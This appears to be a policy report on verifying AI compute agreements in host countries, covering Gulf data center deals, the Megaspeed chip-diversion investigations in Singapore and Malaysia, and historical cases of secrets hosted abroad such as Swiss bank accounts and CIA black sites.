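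The first large approval came in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The announcement did not specify the requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing them as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. Until the requirements are public, a verification body can't tell whether it could rely on the reports.

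Washington then gave up much of this control over the UAE. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced computing equipment without a license. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies operating in the country, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The rule also made the UAE the first Arab country with "A:5" status, an American category for trusted export partners, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

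The Commerce Department's stated reasons for the chip access were trade, Emirati investment and Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the access as a reward for that help.

The host no longer has to prove good behavior before each large purchase. Under a license, an official could refuse the next shipment if G42 failed to file a report. Now the US government would have to withdraw the company's approval or change the rule, a slower and more public step against a wartime partner. The conditions on the earlier licenses may still cover the chips that arrived under them, and an American threat to cut off future chips remains serious because G42 has no comparable supplier that Washington would accept.

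Under the same rule, the department promised to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers bound for the UAE that involve MGX, the state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, which is affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the export decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The payment doesn't prove that MGX bought favorable treatment, but it gives the president a personal connection to the UAE's money, which makes Washington a less independent check on the UAE than its export powers suggest.

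American rules also have the narrow aim of keeping chips, and remote access to them, away from China. G42 could lose its supply of chips if it served a front company for a Chinese developer, so it has a strong reason to turn one away. The reported conditions don't cover the size of the models that American customers train, so they give G42 no reason to monitor OpenAI or report on it. An AI agreement could require both, but it would have to add this as a new duty.

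Where the American rules do apply, they make it harder for a company to escape liability by claiming ignorance. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), written before the July rule, explains that a company can "know" of a violation if it was aware of a high probability of one. In July 2025 an exporter paid a $140 million penalty on that basis. General Prohibition 10 also forbids companies to use, store, finance or service a chip if they know that someone has violated export law in connection with it, so it could apply to a landlord or a lender.

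This gives an operator a reason to withdraw from a suspicious deal, but the prohibition contains no duty to tell anyone.

The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 does more to make two partners watch each other. Officials from both countries took part in the talks, and the document is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but Chavez points out that it is a contract between the companies. It commits them to following American export law and protecting Microsoft's technology from diversion. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft has said that G42 must screen out Chinese customers. If G42 breaks the contract, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

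In September 2024 the American government approved chips for a site where Microsoft runs its cloud service, Azure, inside G42's building. The license limits who can use the service there. The companies have also considered putting the chips and model files in a "vault within a vault", a locked and separately networked area inside the data center. An American company would control the computers, and the host would see little of the computing inside its building.

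Microsoft has an interest in catching G42 because it could lose its export approval if chips were diverted. The contract gives G42 much less reason, and less ability, to catch Microsoft training a forbidden model. The committee consists of the two companies, and arbitration is usually private, so they could settle a dispute without a verification body hearing about it. The agreement also appears to cover only the parts of G42's infrastructure where Microsoft runs its own cloud. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE, apart from the general partnership between the US and UAE governments.

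### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Humain, a Saudi AI company, links the host and the operator even more openly than G42 does. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who effectively runs the country, chairs the company. The table uses Chavez's account to compare Humain's two main projects with those in the UAE. A "side" means a group of parties that would probably decide together whether to report.

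| Project | Who owns the site | Who runs the computers | Sides, without outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Two |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | Two |
| G42's own systems, UAE | G42 | G42 | One |
| AWS and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | AWS | Two |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | One |

AWS and Humain announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in May 2025. AWS would run the cloud service, and Humain would build language models on it. Humain would be the developer and AWS, an American company, would be the operator, which is the reverse of Stargate UAE. If Humain exceeded a limit, AWS could notice from its usage records. AWS would answer to Washington rather than Riyadh, but reporting Humain would put its Saudi business at risk.

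The project with Nvidia has no such second party. Nvidia sells the chips and software, but Humain owns and runs the machines, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips for a planned 500-megawatt site. Saudi officials want to train national models there. A verification body that suspected an undeclared run would have to get its evidence from the Saudi state, through a company that the crown prince chairs. This arrangement is hardly hosting, because the developer is Saudi. It would become third-country hosting if Humain rented capacity to a foreign developer, and a tenant hiding a run would have to trust that one state-controlled company to keep it secret.

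Humain plans to expand far beyond its first site. On the day of the American approval in November 2025, it announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and to develop data centers with Elon Musk's company xAI, including another 500-megawatt site, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). The approval covered up to 35,000 chips, about 6 percent of that number. The July 2026 rule was for the UAE, so Humain probably still needs American consent for most of the chips it wants and has more reason than G42 to keep American officials satisfied.

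Saudi Arabia had less formal oversight when Chavez compared the projects, with neither a government partnership like the UAE's nor a company agreement like Microsoft's. The Commerce Department has since referred to an AI partnership agreement with Saudi Arabia, but the reported oversight still consists mainly of license conditions and the companies' own checks.

Outside investors could add some independence. In September 2026 Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's report *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). These investors would expect accounts, which might show more capacity than Humain had declared. But they would lose money if inspectors shut a data center, and they would have little reason to ask what models were trained there.

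### The Iranian strikes and the redesigned campus

The war with Iran has given the Gulf states a new reason to keep data centers out of sight. Iranian attacks in March 2026 caused structural damage at two AWS sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings also describes power loss and flooding from the fire suppression systems. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

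In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters the location, which had not been publicly known and is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Iran evidently found the site even though the partners had announced the project without saying where it was, which suggests that a capable intelligence service can locate a project of this size without the host's help.

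The UAE is now revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters expected the single campus to become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would probably continue at the existing site with extra protection, and the rest would be spread out. Officials were considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The designers were adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, and G42 said only that it kept the project's details under review.

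Dispersal alone would not hide the network. Satellites reliably find data centers of 10 megawatts or more. If the UAE split the other 4 gigawatts into 200-megawatt sites, it would have 20 of them, each 20 times that size. It would need about 400 sites to bring each one down to 10 megawatts. Even a data center inside a mountain needs a power supply, roads and a way to get rid of its heat.

The redesign would make it harder to measure what each site contains. Satellite analysts estimate how much computing a data center holds from its visible buildings and cooling equipment, some of which rock would hide. Extra backup power and cooling would make the estimate less reliable, because an analyst could mistake spare equipment for evidence of more chips, or working equipment for spares. An inspector might know that a mountain contained a data center without knowing whether it held 20,000 or 100,000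 chips. The verification body would then depend more on customs files, electricity records and visits, all of which the host controls.

The host would also have a good excuse to refuse. A list of data centers with their locations, layouts and power supplies is useful both to inspectors and to an enemy choosing targets. The UAE could reasonably worry that a list it gave to an international body would reach Iran. Military data in the same building would give it another reason to keep inspectors out. Someone hiding a breach could give the same reasons. An agreement could reduce the problem by restricting the locations to a small, secure group at the verification body, or by having inspectors check the chips through devices that don't transmit their location, though engineers had not yet fully tested many of these devices.

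The strikes also tie the host more closely to Washington. The UAE relies on American forces at Al Dhafra while Iran threatens the sites the UAE built for American companies. Brookings doubts that interceptors and hardened buildings would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, and says that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. It also expects that concentrating training clusters abroad could lead the United States to make more security commitments to defend them. The two countries would then depend on each other, because the UAE would need protection and Washington would have expensive American computing to protect there.

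A host in this position would probably tell the United States about a breach by a Chinese customer, because it has promised to keep China out and would lose a great deal if caught breaking that promise. It would be much less likely to report an American developer to an international body without first asking Washington. The UAE's report would matter most if Washington wanted the breach kept quiet, but the UAE would then have to choose between the verification body and the country that helps defend it against Iranian missiles.

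## What did the Megaspeed affair show about hosts and operators in Southeast Asia?

In the Gulf, one state often backs the host, the landlord and the operator. In Malaysia these are usually separate parties, often from different countries, so a breach there should give more people a reason to disclose it. The best test of this so far is the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies the allegation, and no government has yet proved it.

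More is known about how Megaspeed's business partners behaved. After American officials began to investigate, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, one landlord replaced it with another tenant, and a second landlord moved to end its lease. Both landlords told their lenders. There is no public sign that either went to the authorities, although someone sent Singapore an anonymous tip.

### Malaysia's data centers and their Chinese customers

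Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, and people in the industry estimate that roughly half of it serves the Chinese market, as Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The estimate covers data centers of every kind, so the Chinese share of AI computing could be higher or lower. Data centers made up 43.9 percent, or 95.8 billion ringgit, of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total approved for data centers since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

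Some Chinese demand goes through "neoclouds", small cloud companies like Megaspeed that rent out AI chips. Until November 2026 the industry widely treated renting to customers in China as lawful, because no chip entered the country. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a loophole that Washington has now moved to close. Shipping chips to China without an American license was always a violation, and American investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing so.

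Malaysia did not closely regulate the movement of AI chips or the use of data centers. Importers need no license to bring the chips in. Since July 2025, after earlier allegations of smuggling, exporters have needed a permit to send American AI chips out. When the scandal broke in November 2026, no rule required data centers to name their end users, though the government has moved toward one. A landlord therefore had no legal reason to ask who was logging in to its tenant's machines. For shipments before July 2025, customs officers would have had no permit applications to compare with the chips in the data centers.

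Nvidia filled part of the gap through contracts that, according to Teoh, require its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and limit their Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. If half of the country's capacity serves China, either many Nvidia partners are close to that limit or operators outside the partner program handle much of the Chinese business.

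### The investigations

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. This date comes from a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on November 16, partly to correct press reports.

Singapore's investigation began separately. According to Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), police and customs officers raided 22 locations on February 26, 2025, arrested nine people and prepared to charge three men the next day. A few days later the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that the American suppliers Dell and Supermicro had sold servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Officials suspected that the buyers had lied about the final destination. Shanmugam didn't mention Megaspeed, according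 to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The ministry's *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) lists Megaspeed among the companies that police began investigating that month and refers back to the press conference.

Malaysia also knew about the servers early. On March 3, 2025, its trade ministry announced an inquiry into Nvidia chips that had reportedly moved from Singapore to Malaysia. The inquiry team included the police and the customs department, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*.

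Three governments were now looking at servers on similar routes, but they shared little information. Singapore learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed only on June 24, 2025, when American agents carried out an end-use check. Such a visit is meant to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the declared buyer is using them. Singaporean police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day and took her passport. The American statement describes the visit as a joint operation with Singaporean officers. Neither government has given the result of the check in these accounts.

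To prove that a declaration made in Singapore was false, Singaporean police then had to find out where the servers ended up, but the evidence was in other countries. An AI inspector could face the same problem. The police also wanted information about Supermicro, which the ministry said had cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked American authorities for help with the company on July 7, 2025, and several times from September onward. By November 2026, the ministry wrote, it had received "limited information or assistance."

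In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to tie Alice Huang to false declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, barred her from returning and handed back her passport, and she left the same day. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations started, and a small operator's managers can leave a country much faster than its machines can be moved.

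### The scandal and the blacklisting

Most of this was out of public view until the weekend of November 7, 2026, when press reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Megaspeed on front pages. He lost his job for about two weeks because of the reports.

Malaysia's public position shifted within days. On November 10 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority." On November 13 the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips that Speedmatrix had imported had left the country. It added that it had never cleared Speedmatrix or its parent, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).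 Any visits officials had made to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of routine monitoring. By November 18, two days after Washington restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies, Malaysia was telling its data centers to comply with American chip rules.

Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about the matter, but Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers. Both statements could be true if the request was informal or didn't name Megaspeed. Even so, 20 months after they first looked into servers arriving from Singapore, Malaysian officials were still trying to establish whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country.

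Singapore and the United States discussed the case in Washington on November 12 and 13 and agreed to keep talking (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and a Thai unit, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Anyone who wants to supply them with goods covered by American export rules now needs a license, which officials will refuse by default.

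The department's stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing contains no finding that diversion occurred. The joint statement a week earlier also left open whether a crime had occurred, promising to pursue any criminal conduct "that may have occurred."

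Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). It has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The audit would largely settle the smuggling question if independent auditors could match the chips Megaspeed bought to machines in its racks, but it would settle much less if Megaspeed controlled it.

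### What each party knew and stood to lose

The table gives the earliest sign of trouble that each party is known to have had. Some probably knew more, or knew it sooner.

| Party | Earliest known sign | At stake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's government | Anonymous tip, by February 2025 | Reputation as a trusted trading hub | Investigated, charged others, sought records abroad |
| Malaysia's government | Servers arriving from Singapore, March 2025 | Over two-fifths of approved investment | Opened an inquiry, required export permits from July 2025, checked Speedmatrix's chips in November 2026 |
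| Nvidia | American request for records, May 2025 | American goodwill and export licenses | Stopped selling to Megaspeed, June 2025 |
| Bridge, a landlord | American suspicion, by February 2026 | A larger loan and a sale of shares | Replaced Megaspeed and told lenders, by February 2026 |
| DayOne, a landlord | Press reports, by April 2026 | Loans and a planned stock listing | Moved to end the lease, November 2026 |
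| JPMorgan and Citigroup | Bridge's memo, probably February 2026 | Loans, and their standing with American regulators | Drafted stricter loan terms before the scandal |
| Chinese customers | None known | Access to chips they can't buy | No public response |

Nvidia was the first of the companies to act. In May 2025 American investigators asked it for records of everything it had sold to Megaspeed, directly or through others, and in June it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia may have had grounds for suspicion earlier, because its partner terms gave it some information about customers that governments in the region lacked. The joint statement does not indicate that Nvidia volunteered any of this information.

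Bridge Data Centres, based in Singapore and owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, was the larger of the two landlords. It moved 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Megaspeed to another cloud company, Zenlayer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. At about a kilowatt per H100, that capacity could support some 68,000 chips. At the average speed in the earlier example from Heim and colleagues, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 80 days. A neocloud with one big lease could therefore host a training run of the size President Biden's order was meant to catch.

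Bridge had strong financial reasons to remove a suspected smuggler. It had raised $2.8 billion for its Malaysian sites in March 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Bain Capital-backed Bridge Data Centres* (2025), and wanted to expand the loan to at least $5 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). In January 2026 Bain was already considering selling a stake in the business, which was worth several billion dollars, and any serious buyer would have asked about the tenants. Bridge sent its lenders a memo about the change in February. By November Bain was looking to sell 40 to 50 percent of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026).

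The switch to Zenlayer also shows why withdrawal was attractive to Bridge. Chips and power were scarce, so Bridge could find another tenant and probably lost Megaspeed's rent only briefly. A report to the police would have raised questions about how Megaspeed became a tenant, while Bridge was asking banks for more money. In terms of the silence condition, r was low for Bridge, and withdrawing was better for it than either reporting or carrying on.

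DayOne Data Centers, also based in Singapore, waited longer. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia, enough for about 18,000 H100s. By April 2026 the press had reported both the American suspicions and Bridge's decision, so if Speedmatrix was already a tenant, DayOne had at least seven months' public warning. DayOne began contacting lenders on November 24, the day after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that DayOne had put its preparations for a US stock listing on hold. All these details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Reuters repeated the story in *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) but could not immediately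 verify it.

A third company, YTL Power, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the first days of the scandal, though no one showed that it had done anything wrong. Its parent company is an Nvidia cloud partner in Malaysia, and investors were trying to guess how much of YTL Power's capacity Megaspeed used. If shareholders in a listed company couldn't find out who its tenants were, an inspector without legal powers would have had little chance of finding out.

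The Chinese customers, who fill the role of developer here, are the least visible party, and the American and Singaporean statements don't name them. A customer that only rented computing was unlikely to think it had broken a rule, and might never have known whether Megaspeed was also shipping chips elsewhere. It had nothing to report and would have lost a good deal if the authorities closed its supplier.

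### Lenders as a source of pressure

Banks were involved at nearly every stage of the affair. A landlord borrows against expected rent, so a tenant that may lose its chips or its license puts the loan at risk. Both landlords told their lenders when they dropped Megaspeed, but no one has cited a law that required them to tell a government.

JPMorgan and Citigroup lent to Bridge in 2025 while it was doing business with Megaspeed, which The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* treats as an oversight. The banks could hardly have known of the American investigation in March 2025, when even Singapore didn't, but they could have asked for a list of tenants and looked into the largest. From January 2026, they also had another interest in Bridge's reputation, because they were advising Bain on the sale of its stake in Bridge, according to Bloomberg's *Bain Is Said to Tap Citi,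 JPMorgan for Bridge Data Centres Deal* (2026).

The two banks later became stricter. Their draft terms for a new loan of up to $6.6 billion made Bridge responsible for following American export controls and the Entity List. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that a breach could let the banks declare a default, which would normally let them demand repayment. The banks' head offices in New York made the decision before the scandal broke. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had changed nothing, since American banks faced the greater risk.

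A clause like this gives a landlord a reason to investigate its tenants before signing a lease, which Malaysian law did not. But it also discourages the landlord from admitting a breach once one has happened. A landlord that found a violation in one of its halls might put the whole loan at risk by reporting it, and would do better to find a new tenant and describe the change to its lenders as routine. The banks could reduce this effect by promising not to call a default over a breach that the borrower had reported promptly.

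After the scandal, companies with no connection to Megaspeed also came under pressure. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. One executive at a local investment bank said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you." This gives a landlord that suspects its tenant a reason to remove the tenant early and quietly, but also a reason to keep investigators away.

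### Did anyone report Megaspeed before its exposure?

For the most part, Megaspeed's partners withdrew only after exposure, which came in stages. Nvidia reacted to a private request from investigators, 17 months before the scandal. Bridge and the two American banks reacted before the scandal but after the American investigation had started. DayOne reacted only to the blacklisting.

The order in which companies pulled back matches how much each depended on the United States. Nvidia is American, Bridge has an American owner, and the banks that changed their terms answer to American regulators. DayOne is Singaporean but wanted an American stock listing. The Asian and European lenders had the weakest ties to the United States and changed nothing. With so few companies, the pattern could be a coincidence, or it could reflect who heard the news first. If dependence on the United States does explain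 it, the withdrawals are evidence of American leverage more than of a general reluctance to be involved in a breach.

Someone did inform a government, well before any company is known to have acted. Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip, which had not come from any country, started the server investigation in February 2025. The ministry's later statement makes it likely that the same investigation covered Megaspeed.

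It is much less clear what kind of informant this was. An employee of one of the buyers would count as a defector from inside the scheme, while a rival reseller or a suspicious shipping clerk would not. The tip may also have concerned only the three men whom Singapore charged first. Shanmugam said that case was unrelated to evading American export controls, though he thought the servers might contain controlled parts. The tip shows that information about hidden shipments can reach an honest police force without a reward or a treaty, but not that an operator or a landlord will provide it.

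There may also have been reports that nobody has made public. Investigators seldom name their sources, and the "proactive monitoring" that led the Commerce Department to Megaspeed in 2024 could have included a tip from a competitor or an employee. Outsiders also could not tell whether a landlord had spoken to American agents in confidence.

News of the withdrawals leaked. Bridge's February memo reached the press by early April, and DayOne's messages to its lenders reached it in nine days. Neither landlord intended to inform the public, but a notice to a group of banks informs many people who have no obligation to the tenant. In the leak formula, each bank adds to n. A verification body could require lenders to pass on any notice that a landlord had dropped a large computing tenant over legal concerns, though landlords might respond by writing vaguer notices.

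### How far the case tests an AI agreement

Most of Megaspeed's open activity was renting American chips to Chinese customers, a recognized business until November 2026. Landlords who kept quiet about it weren't hiding anything, so their silence is poor evidence of what they would do if the same business violated a treaty. Only the alleged smuggling resembles a secret breach, and there is no public evidence that the landlords or the customers knew of it.

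If the smuggling did happen, it needed little collusion. Someone had to buy the servers, declare a false destination and move them on from Malaysia. Malaysian officials only had to accept the declaration, and the landlord only had to lease out the space. This fits the pattern of a sale to a barred customer. The American and Singaporean statements do not accuse any landlord or Malaysian official of taking part.

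A landlord might still have held useful evidence without realizing it, because servers that have left a building draw no power there. If a tenant leased 18 megawatts, said it had filled the space and used only three, even a monthly electricity bill would show the difference. Late deliveries or too few customers could also explain the gap, but inspectors could use the bill to decide which hall to visit first. A landlord's crude records are therefore more useful for detecting missing chips than for detecting a forbidden training run, where the machines are present and busy.

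The governments were also enforcing something different from what a treaty would require. The chip controls are American rules, and Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so its police had to look for a domestic offense, fraud by false declaration. They were still fairly active. Between February 2025 and July 2026 Singapore charged four individuals and four companies with offenses that carry up to 20 years in prison, and in November Tom's Hardware reported a charge against another executive over 917 servers. Singapore evidently judged that prosecutions would help protect its large trading business.

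Malaysia had the stronger reason to move slowly, because the chips were in its data centers, which had become central to its investment boom. It took little visible action on Speedmatrix until Washington applied public pressure, and then it hardly resisted. A treaty would give both governments their own obligations to deal with such a breach, but it wouldn't change Malaysia's interest in the investment.

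An agreement would help most by bringing together evidence held in different countries. The suppliers' sales records were in the United States, the declarations were in Singapore, and the customs files and buildings were in Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said. A verification body entitled to all three sets of records could have compared the number of servers sold with the number in the data halls, without waiting for one government to answer another's letters.

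American pressure would not always be available, however. Washington wanted Megaspeed stopped and could threaten the chip supplier, the banks and the landlords. If the suspected developer were American and Washington were willing to tolerate its breach, Nvidia would receive no request for records and the New York banks would have no reason to rewrite their loans. The landlords might then keep the tenant for as long as it paid.

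The withdrawals also made investigators' work harder, because a neocloud that loses its lease has to move its machines. DayOne started to remove Speedmatrix while Malaysian customs officers were still trying to work out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. Unless someone counts the chips before the move, they will be harder to trace afterward, even if Megaspeed has done nothing wrong. An agreement could require a landlord to notify the verification body before it evicts a large computing tenant and to keep the machines in place until inspectors have recorded them.

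## How did other secrets hosted in a third country come out?

The Megaspeed investigations are still open, so we may still learn that an insider tipped off a government. Older secrets that one country hid for another have had time to come out, and courts, parliaments and inspectors have examined several. Swiss banks concealed foreign clients' money. Poland, Romania and Lithuania housed secret CIA prisons. A Swiss company sold rigged cipher machines on behalf of American and West German spies, and Syria built a nuclear reactor with North Korean help. Companies that shared the secret handed over evidence only in the banking case. No host government in the four cases volunteered the secret while the leaders who had allowed it were still in power.

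### Swiss banks and their American clients

Since 1934, Swiss law has made it a crime for a banker to reveal a client's identity. Rich Americans used this law to hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Switzerland was the host, the banks resembled operators, and the clients, like a developer breaching an agreement, were the foreign party with something to hide.

The IRS already knew in general terms about the accounts, but the details came from Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, one of Switzerland's largest banks. In 2007 he went to the Justice Department, the IRS, the Senate and the American securities regulator, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Whistleblower Secures $104 Million IRS Award*. He told them that UBS bankers visited the United States to court wealthy customers, managed $20 billion for them and helped them cheat the IRS. Prosecutors charged him anyway.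 He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008 and left prison in August 2012. The next month his lawyers announced that the IRS had awarded him $104 million. They said it was the first award under the agency's whistleblower law, so he had come forward with no precedent that the government would pay.

The IRS called his information "exceptional in both its breadth and depth." UBS paid a $780 million fine, and after the Swiss government changed its tax treaty with the United States, the bank handed over the details of about 4,500 accounts. According to Government Executive's *IRS awards whistleblower $104 million in offshore banking case* (2012), his disclosures also helped an amnesty program in which 35,000 taxpayers declared foreign money and the US government collected more than $5 billion.

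Up to this point one employee had defected and one bank had given way under pressure. On August 29, 2013, the Justice Department made an offer to the other Swiss banks. A bank that came forward by the end of the year could avoid prosecution if it disclosed its business with American clients, closed the accounts of those who still refused to comply with American law, and paid a penalty. It also had to cooperate with American requests for account information under the tax treaty, which gave the banks a lawful way around Swiss secrecy.

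According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Three Banks Reach Resolutions Under Swiss Bank Program*, each bank also had to identify the other banks that had sent money into its secret accounts or taken the money when those accounts closed. A bank that kept quiet therefore had to expect to appear in a competitor's files.

Eighty banks signed agreements and paid a total of more than $1.36 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Final Swiss Bank Program Category 2 Resolution*. The settlements covered more than 34,000 accounts that had held as much as $48 billion, according to USA Today's *U.S. slaps $1.3B in penalties on Swiss banks*. The average penalty was thus about $17 million, and the total was slightly less than 3 percent of the accounts' peak value. Some banks paid far more than the average, including Union Bancaire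 Privée, which admitted that it had conspired with its clients and paid over $187 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution Under Swiss Bank Program*.

A similar offer to data center operators would be less productive than the one to these banks. There are fewer operators to inform on one another, and their logs normally show only chips and hours, whereas a bank's files name the client and the sum. The biggest difference is that the United States wanted the clients exposed because they owed it tax, whereas an AI developer's home government might want the forbidden model as much as the developer does.

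### The CIA's prisons in Europe

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons, known as "black sites," in several countries. In November 2001, according to The Rendition Project's *The Evolution of CIA Torture*, CIA officials worried that involving a foreign country would bring "uncontrollable risks" to security. They dropped these objections in March 2002, when the agency captured a man it wrongly believed was al-Qaeda's third-in-command.

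Their concern soon proved justified at the first site, in Thailand. Within a month the CIA estimated that at least ten Thai officials knew about it, and the agency closed it that December. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2015), the CIA then ran sites in Poland from December 2002 to September 2003, in Romania from then until November 2005, and in Lithuania from February 2005 to March 2006.

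Some of these hosts bargained. One, which reporters took to be Poland, at first refused to accept a group of prisoners that included Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged planner of the September 11 attacks. It gave way after the American ambassador spoke to its political leaders. A month later the CIA made a side payment of millions of dollars to the country, and the country's officials were "now flexible" about the number of prisoners and the closing date. Transitions Online (2014) quotes this account from a US Senate report, in which censors had removed the country's name and the exact sum.

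The Washington Post revealed the CIA's secret prison network on November 2, 2005. Priest (2005) based the story on current and former intelligence officials and on diplomats from three continents, while CIA officers were arguing about whether the system was legal and could last. Usually only the president and a few senior intelligence officers in each host country knew of a prison there. The CIA probably had more people who could talk, because it had to staff and supply the whole network. One of the foreign sources may have come from a host country, but there is no sign that any host government authorized a disclosure.

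At the request of American officials, the Post did not name the European hosts. Romania still demanded that its site be closed, within hours according to the Senate report, which Lincoln Daily News quotes without the country's name. By November 5 the CIA had flown the remaining prisoners out. Morocco had already ended the CIA's use of a prison there in February 2005, after months of friction. Both governments withdrew without informing anyone. Romania also acted so quickly that the building was empty before an investigator could see it, and DayOne's eviction of Speedmatrix might have had the same effect.

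Governments across Eastern Europe denied the story, as NPR's *Secret CIA Prisons Raise Human Rights Concerns* (2005) reported that week. Routine border guard records later did much to disprove Poland's denial. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organization, obtained the records and published them in 2010. According to Liberties, they showed that seven Gulfstream jets had carried 20 people between Afghanistan, Dubai, Morocco and a small airport near the Polish site while the prison was open.

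In July 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland in cases brought by two former prisoners. One of the rulings, *Husayn (Abu Zubaydah) v. Poland* (2014), became final in February 2015. Opinio Juris' *ECHR Rules Against Poland in CIA Black Sites Case* (2014) reproduces the judges' finding that Poland had known what the CIA was doing and had helped to disguise the flights. The judges also found that Poland had failed in its duty to cooperate with the court, according to Statewatch's *ECHR*. Leszek Miller, who was prime minister when the prison operated, still insisted to reporters that "such a prison did not exist," Associated Press reported. Statewatch's *CIA torture report* recorded that Poland admitted to the prison only in December 2014, after the Senate had published its findings. That was nine years after the Post's story. The court ruled against Romania and Lithuania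 in 2018.

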